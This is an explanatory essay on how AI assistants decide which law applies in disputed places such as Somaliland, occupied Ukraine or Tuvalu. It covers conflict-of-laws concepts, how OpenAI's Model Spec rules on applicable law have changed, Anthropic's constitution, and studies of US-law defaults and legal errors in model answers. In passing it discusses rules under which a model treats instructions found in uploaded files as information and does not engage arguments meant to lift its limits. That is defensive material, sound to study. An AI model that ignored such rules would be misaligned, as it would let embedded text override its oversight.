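# How AI assistants should decide which law applies when jurisdiction is contested or has no territory

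## What does it mean for a law to apply to a user's request?

People ask AI assistants legal questions, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit, how to register a foreign marriage, or who inherits a house. The answer nearly always depends on the place, since each legal system has its own rules on such things. An assistant can usually answer once the user names the place, but sometimes the name isn't enough. Somaliland, in the Horn of Africa, has governed itself since 1991, yet almost no government recognizes it as a state. An assistant asked about the law there must first decide whose law it means.

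Courts have faced that problem repeatedly over the past century, and lawyers have developed concepts for dealing with it. An assistant can use many of these concepts, but with some care, because its position differs from a court's.

### Three ways law enters a request

A law can be the subject of a user's question. It can govern what the user plans to do. It can also bind the developer, the company that trains the model and offers it to the public.

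A mother in Germany might ask how Texas regulates home schooling, then want help withdrawing her children from school. The assistant should report Texas law accurately because she asked about it, but that law does not bind her. German law does, and it requires children to attend school. Even an accurate description of the Texas rules could leave her worse off if she took them as permission to withdraw her children. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, state that the company's rules are no substitute for the legal requirements on users.

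The developer has legal duties of its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an accusation from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. According to the group, OpenAI had not published risk assessments that it had committed to publishing, and may have broken Californian law as a result. That dispute had nothing to do with any user's question. Still, a developer's legal position can shape the answers its models give. A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company listed protecting itself from legal harm among its goals, and promised openness about significant changes to model behaviour that it makes because of local laws. (OpenAI announced a newer version, dated 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial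 AI*.)

So the mother in Germany might get a narrower answer than either German or Texas law requires, for reasons to do with the company. She might also get American law presented as if it were hers.

### Which court, which law, whose judgments

Conflict of laws, or private international law, is the set of rules a court uses when a case has a foreign element. *Conflict of Laws* (Collier, 2001) divides the English rules into three topics. Jurisdiction is the court's competence to hear the case. Choice of law determines which legal system's rules, English or foreign, will decide it. Recognition and enforcement of judgments concerns the effect a court gives to a foreign court's decision. The forum is the court that hears the case, or the country it sits in.

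Collier illustrates the first two topics with a divorce. A couple marry in France, and the wife later asks an English court for a divorce. The husband lives in France and has his permanent home there, which raises the question of whether the court has jurisdiction. If he also argues that the marriage was never valid because the ceremony broke French rules, the court must decide whether French or English law determines its validity. Recognition would come up if they had divorced in France instead and the wife now wanted to remarry in England.

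English courts recognise a foreign divorce obtained through legal proceedings if it is effective in the country where the couple obtained it and if, at the relevant date, at least one spouse was habitually resident in that country, domiciled there, or a national of it. In a judgment on The National Archives website, a judge found that a Ukrainian divorce met this test, partly because the wife was a Ukrainian national.

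Habitual residence, domicile and nationality are connecting factors, which are facts that tie a question to a legal system. Courts use different factors for different questions. Domicile is roughly the country a person treats as a permanent home, although English law also assigns everyone a domicile at birth.

| Connecting factor | Law it selects | A question courts often settle this way |
|---|---|---|
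| A person's domicile | *lex domicilii* | Who inherits a dead person's movable property |
| Place of the wedding | *lex loci celebrationis* | Whether the ceremony took a valid form |
| Place of a wrongful act | *lex loci delicti* | Whether a careless driver must pay |
| Location of property | *lex situs* | Who owns a piece of land |

The factor a court uses to choose the law can decide a case, and American lawyers have changed their minds about which factor to use. Roosevelt, chief drafter of the third *Restatement of Conflict of Laws*, a systematic statement of the field for American courts, describes the change in *Choice of Law and Statutory Specifications of Scope*. The first *Restatement*, of 1935, treated every legal event as happening where the last act needed to complete it occurred, so the law of the place of injury governed an accident. If a married couple from New York crashed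 their car over the border in Connecticut, Connecticut law would decide whether one spouse could sue the other, even if nothing else tied the couple to Connecticut.

Courts and scholars came to find such results arbitrary. The second *Restatement* gave judges a list of contacts to weigh, which worked better but took a lot of effort. Under the draft third version, a court first works out which states' laws cover the facts. If those laws conflict, it picks the most appropriate one for the particular issue. When the issue is how someone behaved, the place where they acted usually matters most. For example, a court would judge a driver's speed by the limit where they were driving. When the issue is who should bear a loss, as in lawsuits between spouses, the parties' home state tends to matter more.

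According to Roosevelt, no state can tell another state's courts which law to prefer when two laws overlap. The same facts can therefore fall under one law in one court and a different law in another, without either court making an error. For example, the European Commission's *Divorce and separation* explains that common EU rules settle which court international spouses should apply to, but only some member states share rules on which law that court then uses. According to the British legal-information site Advicenow, many couples can divorce in more than one country, provided the country they choose recognises the marriage. A same-sex couple who married in England could not divorce in Russia. Courts often base such refusals on the public policy exception, which lets them reject foreign law that offends the basic values of their own legal system.

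In conflict of laws, a "foreign" legal system need not belong to a foreign state. An English court treats Scots law as foreign law, and New York and Connecticut are separate systems under the *Restatement*. Conflict of laws covers private matters such as contracts, accidents, property and family. Collier excludes criminal, constitutional and administrative cases, but notes that the validity of a marriage may still come up in a dispute over immigration or citizenship.

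Choice-of-law rules are limited to private matters, which affects what an assistant can safely say about the law that binds the user. A court choosing between French and English marriage law applies only one of them, but the criminal or immigration laws of two states can both bind the same person. Complying with one state's law is generally no defence to breaking the other's.

### States, governments and recognition

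A connecting factor points a court to a place, but this settles which law applies only if people agree whose law is in force there. In *Recognition in Australian Private International Law*, Underhill and Pender imagine that a dangerous driver hits their car in Hargeisa, the capital of Somaliland. They go home and sue in Australia, where courts apply the law of the place of the wrong. Applying Somalia's law would be a legal fiction, since Somalia's government has had no practical control of Hargeisa for more than three decades. But applying Somaliland's law would put the court at odds with the Australian government, which treats the territory as part of Somalia.

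Recognition is a government's formal acceptance that an entity is a state, or that a body is the government of one. Those are separate decisions. A state holds rights and duties in international law, and its government is the body with the legal capacity to exercise them. For example, hardly anyone doubts that Belarus is a state, but people dispute who may act in its name.

The usual test of statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American states. It has four criteria:

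- a permanent population
- a defined territory
- a government
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states

Lawyers disagree about whether an entity needs recognition from other states to become a state. Under the declaratory theory, it becomes a state as soon as it meets the criteria for statehood, and recognition only acknowledges this. Under the constitutive theory, recognition is part of what makes it a state. Some supporters of the constitutive theory also hold that governments have a legal duty to recognise any entity that meets the criteria.

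Both theories have awkward results. No state recognised Somaliland until Israel did in December 2025. If recognition makes a state, then Somaliland is now a state for Israel but not for governments that withhold recognition, and statehood is no longer a single fact. The declaratory theory avoids this, but somebody still has to judge whether an entity meets the criteria, and in practice the judges are other governments with their own interests.

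The traditional test for recognising a government is effective control, meaning the actual power to govern a place and enforce rules there, whether or not that power is lawful. In 1950 Britain proposed a version of this test to the United Nations, under which a government would represent a member state if it controlled all or nearly all of the national territory and most of the population obeyed it, in a way that appeared permanent. Some countries have recognised any regime that passes the test, while others, at one time including the United States, have asked for more, such as a commitment to democracy.

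The government in effective control of a territory is often not the one with lawful title to it. Russia occupies parts of Ukraine in violation of international law, so it has control there without title. Most governments regard Hargeisa as part of Somalia, but Somalia's government does not run the city. A government in exile claims to be a state's lawful government but operates outside the state's territory and has little or no control over it. For someone who lives in such a place, control determines which office registers a birth and which police force answers a call. Title, or other governments' opinion of it, affects whether an official abroad will accept the birth certificate.

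Opinions about who holds title to a place also change. Nauru withdrew its recognition of Taiwan in January 2024. Australia recognised Palestine in September 2025, and within days the leader of the Australian opposition had promised to reverse the decision. Underhill and Pender point out that such a change leaves questions unresolved, because later litigation may concern earlier events. A lawyer who answers a question about a contested place therefore needs both the date of the event and the date of the answer.

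### How an assistant differs from a court

A court sits in a particular country and applies that country's conflict-of-laws rules. If the status of a foreign entity is in doubt, the court can ask its own government for its view, as English and Australian courts have traditionally done. An assistant does not sit in any country, so it has no conflict-of-laws rules of its own and no government to consult.

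The assistant could answer as if the question were before a particular country's courts. The law of the developer's home country binds the developer, but that is no reason to treat a Kenyan's question about a Somaliland wedding as if it had come before a judge in San Francisco. The user's own country is a better guess, but it may also be wrong. The wife in Collier's example might write to the assistant while on holiday in Spain, and Spanish law would not help her.

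Often the assistant does not know the user's country. Many companies build their own products on a developer's model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the assistant in such a product cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the company that built it, let alone where that person is. Guessing can lead to wrong advice. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report of accountants who had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

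Courts also gather evidence from the parties' documents, from witnesses, and from experts on foreign law. Judges sometimes decide without expert evidence, as in the Ukrainian case, where the judge saw no reason to doubt that the divorce was effective in Ukraine. In a contested case, the opposing party can challenge an assumption like that. An assistant can look up a statute or read a certificate that the user uploads, but it normally has only the user's account. It cannot question the other parent in a custody dispute or the registrar who signed a certificate.

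An assistant also doesn't know every country's law equally well. *Place Matters* (2025) reports that leading models invent legal facts at significantly different rates depending on the place. A judge who is unsure of foreign law is generally aware of being unsure, but an assistant may describe a little-documented legal system wrongly and sound as fluent as when it describes a familiar one correctly.

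A judge works within one legal system, but a single AI model answers users in nearly every country and may well advise both sides of the same territorial dispute on the same afternoon. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists respect for local laws among the things that make AI locally relevant. In most cities it is clear enough which laws those are, but it is unclear in Hargeisa, which Somaliland governs and Somalia claims.

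An assistant has some advantages over a court. A court has to decide the case before it, for example by granting or refusing a divorce, and its decision binds the parties. An assistant's answer isn't binding, and the assistant can first ask where the user intends to use a document. It can also report that two authorities would treat the same document differently, without choosing between them.

### Four requests

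In each of the following requests, the user can say exactly which place or people they mean, but the authority behind the law is disputed.

- A couple who married in Hargeisa hold a marriage certificate from the Somaliland authorities. One of them is applying to join the other in Britain, and they ask whether the certificate will count there.
- A Belarusian who lives abroad has a passport from the Belarusian opposition in exile, which does not govern Belarus. She asks whether she can travel on it, and wants help with a form that requires a passport number.
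- A Tuvaluan who lives in Australia is expecting a child, and asks whose citizen the child will be if Tuvalu's islands become uninhabitable. Tuvalu might then be a deterritorialised state, one that continues in law after losing some or all of its habitable land.
- The grandmother of a Native American child is in a custody dispute with a couple who are not Native American. She asks whether the tribe's court or the state's court will decide, and whether the judge will apply the tribe's own law. That law is an Indigenous legal order, with sources and authorities of its own, whether or not the surrounding state gives it effect.

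## Whose law do developers tell their models to follow?

OpenAI's Model Spec has included a rule called "Comply with applicable laws" since its first version. For most requests, "applicable" is clear enough, but if someone asks about the deposit on a flat in Hargeisa, the rule helps only after someone has decided whether Somaliland's or Somalia's law applies.

The Spec covers the models in ChatGPT and those that other companies build into their own products. OpenAI calls these companies "developers", but "business customers" is clearer because OpenAI is a developer too. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists eight versions of the Spec: a first draft on 8 May 2024, five revisions in 2025 and two in 2026, the latest on 29 October.

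### How the rule changed

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* contains the first wording of the rule, under which the model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". In a note to the rule, OpenAI acknowledged that legality can depend on where the business customer and the user are. A model that followed this version had to work out whether the user's plan was legal for that user, so when asked about growing cannabis, it had to determine which jurisdiction's law applied.

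The newsletter writer Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the law does not require this, at least in the United States. For example, American law generally lets a columnist urge readers to defy a statute. OpenAI asked for compliance with the law in the rule's title, but for a good deal more in its text.

In February 2025 OpenAI removed the words about promoting and facilitating from its rule on illegal activity. The new version covers only illegal activity by the assistant itself. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the rules at "platform" level, then the highest. A model can apply this version more easily because it has to consider only its own conduct, which is much narrower than everything its users might do.

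OpenAI still restricted help with illegal acts through a different rule. Under the October 2025 rule on hazardous information, the assistant should not give detailed steps for activities that are "illicit" or could harm people or property. OpenAI did not name a country in that rule either. One authority may consider a border crossing illicit while another considers it routine, so the question of jurisdiction remained in the Spec even after OpenAI narrowed the law rule.

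By October 2025 the law rule was longer. OpenAI wrote that the assistant should follow the law that applies, including "applicable local law for local deployments". In a comment beside the rule, the company added that the relevant law can vary with the circumstances, "such as the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". The wording may predate October, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that month's revision describe changes on mental health and the handling of tool outputs but none to the law rule.

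The rule's rank had also changed. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the platform level "root" and placed it above the "system" level, which had previously had equal authority. In the October text, the law rule is at system level. Users and business customers cannot switch off a system-level rule, but OpenAI can vary it for a particular product, for example through a system message, an instruction, possibly hidden from users, that the company adds to a conversation. This suits a rule about local law, which has to differ between countries.

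### What "applicable" leaves open

OpenAI's comment about location is the closest thing in the law rule to a choice-of-law rule. It includes two connecting factors, the business customer's location and the user's location, and the words "such as" leave room for others. OpenAI did not rank them. If a Canadian firm offers a chatbot to someone in Kenya, Canadian and Kenyan law may both apply. That is often the right result, since a firm can usually obey both, but the comment doesn't settle which law to follow when one requires what the other forbids.

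Location also works badly in disputed places, because it assumes that each place belongs to a single jurisdiction. A phone can locate a user to within a few metres, but that position doesn't settle whether the street is legally in Somaliland or Somalia. In the occupied parts of Ukraine, "the jurisdiction where the user is located" could mean Ukraine or Russia. Location is also insufficient for the Tuvaluan parent in Australia, even though the territory is undisputed, because the child's citizenship depends partly on the law of Tuvalu, which may by then have no habitable land.

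The October 2025 rule does not mention recognition, effective control, occupation, governments in exile or Indigenous law. It also does not define "applicable" for cases where two authorities claim the same person or place.

For many requests this silence matters little, because the rule concerns what the assistant itself may do. The couple with the Hargeisa marriage certificate want to know what legal effect the certificate has in Britain. The assistant normally breaks no law by telling them, and answering doesn't require it to obey Somaliland's marriage law. The silence becomes a serious problem when a government restricts what an assistant may tell people and another authority disputes that government's right to do so.

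### Who decides which laws count

OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command. Root rules come first, then OpenAI's system-level instructions, the business customer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. When two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. The ranking has no level for governments, and OpenAI gives no rule for choosing between two conflicting laws.

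A law therefore constrains the model mainly through OpenAI, which can write it into training, detailed policies or a system message. The company has probably decided which laws count before the conversation starts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company does not want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. Having a private company judge whose law applies in Hargeisa is hard to reconcile with that aim, although it is also hard to name a body better placed to decide for every country at once.

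Legal texts that turn up during a conversation have no such force, because under the Spec, quoted text, uploaded files and web pages carry no authority by default, and the assistant treats any instructions in them as information. If the Belarusian user uploads a decree in which the opposition in exile orders everyone to accept its passports, the assistant can explain the decree and who issued it, but neither that decree nor one from the government in Minsk binds the assistant.

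OpenAI also wrote, in a clause that is harder to apply, that the assistant should generally refuse to argue with users about how higher-level rules apply to its current behaviour. This helps when a user claims that no state has authority over him and that the assistant's legal limits have therefore lapsed. Such claims are common in pseudolaw, which copies the form of legal argument but which no court accepts. But a lawyer in Hargeisa who explains which courts hear land cases in the city is giving the kind of context that, according to OpenAI, may determine which law applies. An assistant has to separate facts about who governs a place from arguments about who ought to govern it, and users often offer both in one sentence.

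### Red lines

OpenAI's assistant should follow local law only as far as the company's "red-line principles" allow. These principles apply to every deployment of its models. Nobody may use the models for severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI also rules out targeted exclusion, manipulation and the erosion of participation in civic life, and commits itself to protecting privacy. Where the principles require it, the assistant will still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse.

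The red lines work somewhat like the public policy exception in conflict of laws. If a government ordered a local chatbot to help identify members of a banned religious group, OpenAI's text would call for a refusal, even if the order were valid under local law and the country's borders were undisputed. But OpenAI wrote its red lines and interprets them, whereas a court takes its public policy from its own legal system and a higher court can correct it.

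In a territorial dispute, red lines can rule out an abusive law from either side, but they offer no way to choose between two ordinary laws, such as rival systems for registering land.

OpenAI made further commitments for products that it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. People should have easy access to safety-critical information and be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour. Local adaptation should not override any rule above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI encourages business customers to follow these principles but doesn't require it.

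### Local versions and missing facts

Under the October 2025 rule, when a law forces a local version to leave something out, the assistant must tell the user in each affected response. It must specify what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the removed content, and identify anything it added for legal reasons. The changes must also leave users able to form informed opinions.

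Suppose a country bans describing a breakaway region as independent. A local version of the assistant could leave out the region's own account of its status, but would have to mention that it had omitted material on this point because of that country's law. Readers would then at least know to look elsewhere. The rule does not cover laws that also forbid the notice, though a determined censor would presumably want such a law.

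In February 2026 OpenAI explained how it adapts models for particular countries under its OpenAI for Countries programme. The company was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that drew on the local curriculum. It said localisation might affect language or tone but promised that it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts". OpenAI based this promise on one of the Spec's binding rules, that models should take an objective point of view.

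The promise doesn't mention the Spec's exception for legal compliance, but a few lines later the same post allows for content "omitted due to legal requirements". This weakens the promise, because removing one side's claim from an account of a dispute changes the balance of facts, with or without a notice. Under the two documents, a government cannot get a slanted description of a disputed region just by asking for one to suit local opinion, but it may be able to get content omitted by passing a law.

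This makes the undefined word "applicable" more important. If Somalia banned describing Somaliland as independent, would the ban apply to a user in Hargeisa? Somalia claims the city and most governments accept the claim, but Somali officials could not enforce the ban there. If Somaliland banned describing the city as Somali, its police could enforce the ban, though few governments would regard it as the law of a state. A model could let either ban, or neither, affect its answer and still comply with the Spec.

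OpenAI for Countries makes the question more practical, because running a programme for countries requires deciding what counts as one. The February post refers to "governments and institutions around the world" but gives no test for which of them qualify. Estonia is a straightforward case because no rival government claims to run it.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI said it made the latest revision to the Spec because models now take more consequential actions, and so need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. A contested law is one such situation. The company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chapter on minimising harm replaced "Stay in bounds", which contained the law rule in 2025.

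Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command much the same. OpenAI had changed its explanation of root-level rules to put more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable laws and the exposure of private information, and less on physical harm. Mowshowitz thought this change was for the worse. It also gives more weight to "applicable laws", a term OpenAI had left vague.

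OpenAI's release note on the revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions no new definition of "applicable" and no change to the law rule. The company's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions do not mention either. The latest full wording discussed above is from October 2025.

Some of the 2026 additions bear indirectly on contested law, including one about memory. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT should now carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations, while keeping what a user said separate from what it has inferred. This matters because a user who once mentioned living in Leeds may now be asking about her parents' house in Hargeisa. An assistant that treated Leeds as her location for every question would apply the wrong law without noticing that it had chosen one.

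Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another addition, a default under which the model follows relevant social and professional norms. When those norms permit several reasonable approaches, GPT can briefly explain the trade-offs if it has reason to think the user would want to compare them. The couple from Hargeisa might well want that, for instance if they could either rely on their Somaliland certificate or marry again elsewhere.

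The revision also contains a root-level rule on human oversight, under which GPT's own judgement does not outrank legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing it. "Legitimate" here refers to control over the AI system, so the rule does not help in choosing between rival governments.

Under the October 2025 text, an assistant follows the version of the Spec on which OpenAI trained it and ignores earlier and later ones, so two models on sale in the same week may follow different wordings. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Researchers therefore have to measure which country's law the models assume in practice.

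### Rules that shape the answer

For questions about a disputed place, an assistant relies more on several broader rules than on the law rule. The table lists the main rules in the October 2025 version.

| Rule | Who can override it | Bearing on a contested law |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with applicable laws | OpenAI | Limits the assistant's own conduct |
| Don't provide information hazards | Nobody | No detailed steps for "illicit" activities |
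| Respect the letter and spirit of instructions | Nobody | State assumptions and ask when the request is unclear |
| No other objectives | Nobody | No acting as an enforcer of laws |
| Provide information without giving regulated advice | OpenAI or the business customer | Explain the law without a definitive ruling on the user's case |

When a request is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that holds on any likely reading, or make a safe guess. It should state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate, but avoid trivial ones. If it is acting for the user, it should be more careful, especially about steps that are hard to reverse. Asking every user for their country would be tiresome, and often unnecessary because it is clear from what they wrote. For a place like Hargeisa, though, asking may not help, because the user might reasonably answer "Somaliland" and the assistant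 would still not know whether an official in London or Mogadishu would accept the user's document.

The Spec contains few examples of what to do when the user's location is unknown. In one, the user is in mental distress, and the approved reply gives the American crisis number, labels it as American, and tells anyone outside the United States to contact local services. This reply uses a jurisdictional default, meaning the country that a model assumes when the user names none, but states it openly so that a foreign reader can correct it. In another example, the user types "legal insider trading", and the approved reply refers to rules set by "the country's securities regulator" without naming a country. That sentence is true almost anywhere, but a user who wanted to trade shares would need to know which regulator.

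For legal, medical and financial questions, the assistant should give people information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In OpenAI's examples, a bare diagnosis breaks this rule, and so does a reply to a financial question that is mostly disclaimers. By analogy, the assistant should not just tell the couple from Hargeisa that their marriage is invalid, or send them to a lawyer without explaining anything. A business customer can change this default, so a company that sells legal software might set its assistant to give firmer conclusions.

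Objectivity is the hardest of these rules to apply to territorial disputes. Under the 2026 revision, GPT can take a side when someone asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This rules out telling a user in Mogadishu that Hargeisa is part of Somalia and a user in Hargeisa that it isn't, but doesn't determine what to tell both of them. People on either side can check that Somaliland's authorities run the city, whereas "Hargeisa is in Somalia" is a position that most governments hold and many people in the city reject.

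The August 2026 revision included clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which runs into the same difficulty. A user who asks what "the government of Somaliland" requires may be assuming something that Somalia denies, but correcting every such phrase would itself be taking a side. An assistant can answer the practical part of the question and mention the dispute where it affects the result.

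OpenAI also bars the assistant from adopting law enforcement as its own goal, and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. The Belarusian user can therefore ask about her exile passport without the assistant trying to report her. OpenAI does monitor use, and after human review it may refer cases to law enforcement if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. The Spec does not specify which police force would receive the referral in a place where two authorities each have one.

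### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and Microsoft issued its own document of this kind that September. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and contrasts it with the Claude constitution, which emphasises character and virtue.

Anthropic's constitution lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among many values, such as privacy and access to information, that Claude should weigh when deciding whether and how to help. It also sets some firmer limits, such as barring a business that deploys Claude from directing it to take part in clearly illegal actions against the business's own users. But the constitution has no rule for choosing between two legal systems that both claim to govern the same person or place.

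In its constitution, Anthropic judges the legitimacy of power by whether someone gained it through a process that people widely recognise as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold it to account, and whether its holders act openly. Anthropic uses these criteria to keep Claude from helping anyone seize or entrench power illegitimately. They are the wrong criteria for deciding whose law applies. A military government that took over by force fails on process, yet it may run the only office in the country that registers births. A parent who needs a birth certificate has to know that office's rules, even if Claude should consider the government illegitimate.

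Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed by default on contested political questions, giving balanced information and using neutral wording. The constitution compares Claude in this role to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. Only the mediator fits well for questions about territory, because judges and civil servants serve a particular state and Claude does not.

### States that regulate how people describe territory

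Some governments have made their position on territory binding. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, prohibit providers that serve the public in mainland China from generating content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. The measures do not name any territory, but China's government regards Taiwan as part of China, so a provider whose model described Taiwan as an independent state would run a legal risk there.

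Other, older rules were written with printers in mind. Indian criminal law makes it an offence to publish a map of India that does not match the official survey's maps. Those maps show all of Jammu and Kashmir as Indian, including areas that Pakistan and China control. The drafters had no reason to consider whether an assistant's reply to one user counts as publication.

Such laws settle the matter only for the state that made them. Suppose a user in Delhi asks ChatGPT for a map of Kashmir, and OpenAI has concluded that the Indian rule applies. Under the October 2025 text, the model could follow India's official boundaries but would have to tell the user what it had changed and why. In London, the same user might get a map showing the Line of Control and the claims of India, Pakistan and China, because the only connecting factors OpenAI names are where the user and the business customer are.

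## Which law do models assume in practice?

OpenAI's rule on local law depends on where the user is, but people often ask legal questions, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without saying where they are. A model can ask which country they mean, compare several, keep to general principles, or pick one and answer under its law. Researchers have measured how often models do each of these, how well models know the law once they have a country, and what they say about places that two states claim.

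### Questions that name no country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, on subjects such as taxes, labour protections and free expression. They removed every country name, statute, agency and local term, which left phrases like "Legal protections against discrimination". A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

Four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat) answered the prompts. Each model answered every prompt with no added system prompt, then with an instruction to be helpful and concise, then with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 responses. An annotator fluent in both languages labelled each response by the country whose framework it mainly used, without knowing which model had written it.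 A response could count as American without naming the United States, for example if it relied on the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency.

| Added instruction | Models from | English prompts answered with US law | Chinese prompts answered with Chinese law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| None | China | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Be helpful and concise | US | 30.0% | 44.6% |
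| Be helpful and concise | China | 18.9% | 46.1% |
| Give only one answer | US | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Give only one answer | China | 81.1% | 46.1% |

Across all seven models, with no added instruction, about 24% of answers to English prompts used US law and about 51% of answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese law. Most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of English answers used US law and 53.3% of Chinese answers used Chinese law.

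The instruction to give one answer contained no information about the user's country, so it gave the models no new reason to choose American law. It only stopped them from comparing countries. The rate for Chinese prompts barely changed, because many of those answers still kept to general principles. A company that tells a chatbot built on one of these models to be brief and decisive may unintentionally get much more American law in its answers.

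The language of the prompt influenced the models' choice of law more than the developer's home country did. Under the single-answer instruction, Chinese models used American law for English prompts more often than American models did, and American models almost never used it for Chinese prompts. Language had the same kind of effect on all seven models under all three conditions, though the size of the effect varied. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American law for 25% of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash used it for 54%.

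A second coder relabelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, a good level for this kind of judgement.

The results don't show why language has this effect. Wang and Suresh suggest that English web pages about income tax or labour unions mostly discuss American institutions, while Chinese pages mostly discuss those of the People's Republic of China. The people who rate answers during training may also favour American ones, and a company may add hidden instructions for particular markets. Slight differences in meaning between the English and Chinese prompts could contribute too.

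The study covers only two languages, and its prompts are less natural than real questions. A tenant who asks about a deposit will often mention pounds, a city or a local office, and a model can use those clues. A real user can also correct the model in the next message. The researchers did not measure whether anyone noticed a wrong default, relied on it or suffered harm.

With no added instruction, at most 0.6% of the answers to Chinese prompts relied on the law of a single country other than China or the United States. Unless the annotator counted Taiwanese law as Chinese, the models almost never answered as if the user lived in Taiwan or Singapore. The Chinese prompts printed in the paper use simplified characters, the script of mainland China. Prompts in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, might produce different results.

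### American rules in answers to real questions

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English-language requests for information that people had put to chatbots. They checked models' answers for several faults, including one they call US bias.

Their rubric first checks the question for clues about the country. Mentioning Medicare or an American state signals the United States, and mentioning the NHS signals Britain. If the question contains no clue, an answer fails when it presents American agencies, dollar limits, licences or laws as though they applied everywhere. An answer with the same content passes if it prominently labels that content as American or tells the user to check local rules. The labelled American crisis number in OpenAI's Model Spec would therefore pass.

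In one of the paper's examples, a user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers. The model said yes and listed the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Agriculture and county assessors' offices. A reader in Nairobi could work out that these are American, but would not learn whether Kenyan agencies hire trainees.

The table shows how often each model failed the test for US bias. A single source can confirm the answer to a factual question, while an analytical question requires comparison, judgement or advice.

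| Model | Factual, no web search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no web search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Web search helped Gemini, but Claude's failure rate roughly doubled with it, even though search gives a model access to other countries' official pages. Perhaps an English query that names no country mostly finds American pages, and the model then repeats their content. Ceron and colleagues tested only whether search reduced failures, so they don't report how likely it is that the increases arose by chance.

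These rates are lower than those for the country-free prompts, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable because many of the real questions were about topics like nutrition or relationships, where there may be no national rule to get wrong. Only 247 of the 3,077 fell under judicial and legal information. The rate for legal questions alone could be much higher.

The rates are also rough, because people disagree about what counts as an American default. Two annotators who labelled the same answers reached a kappa of only 0.28 on this fault, and 0.40 after discussing their disagreements, the lowest of any fault they labelled. Another example in the paper is an answer to "Tell me the easiest way to make the most money" that recommended Craigslist and DoorDash, which some readers would call American bias and others would not. An AI judge produced the final scores, and on a small test set it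 matched the human labels for this fault 83% of the time.

### When the model knows the country

If the user names a country, the model doesn't have to assume one, but it may still get that country's law wrong. *Place Matters* used 100 posts about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, each rewritten as a short scenario with no local terms. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were told that the events had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two qualified lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

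The summaries were inaccurate in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some of these errors were trivial, as when a model correctly said that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days but cited the wrong subsection. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%, a wider gap between the cities.

The models usually named a real statute but misreported what it said, which is harder for a user to spot than an invented statute. They almost never invented a whole one. The worst case was the tenancy act of New South Wales, the state that contains Sydney. The models cited it 32 times, and the lawyers found an error every time. For the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole of Australia, the error rate was 39%. The study's possible explanation is that models learn a law better when more websites discuss it, and therefore make more errors about the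 laws of small jurisdictions. If so, they should make more errors about the laws of Somaliland and Tuvalu than about Sydney's, but the study covers only three large, English-speaking cities.

Each model also answered each question ten times. The more often a model repeated an answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to contain an error. A company could treat infrequent repetition as a rough warning sign, though it would have to run the model several times for each question.

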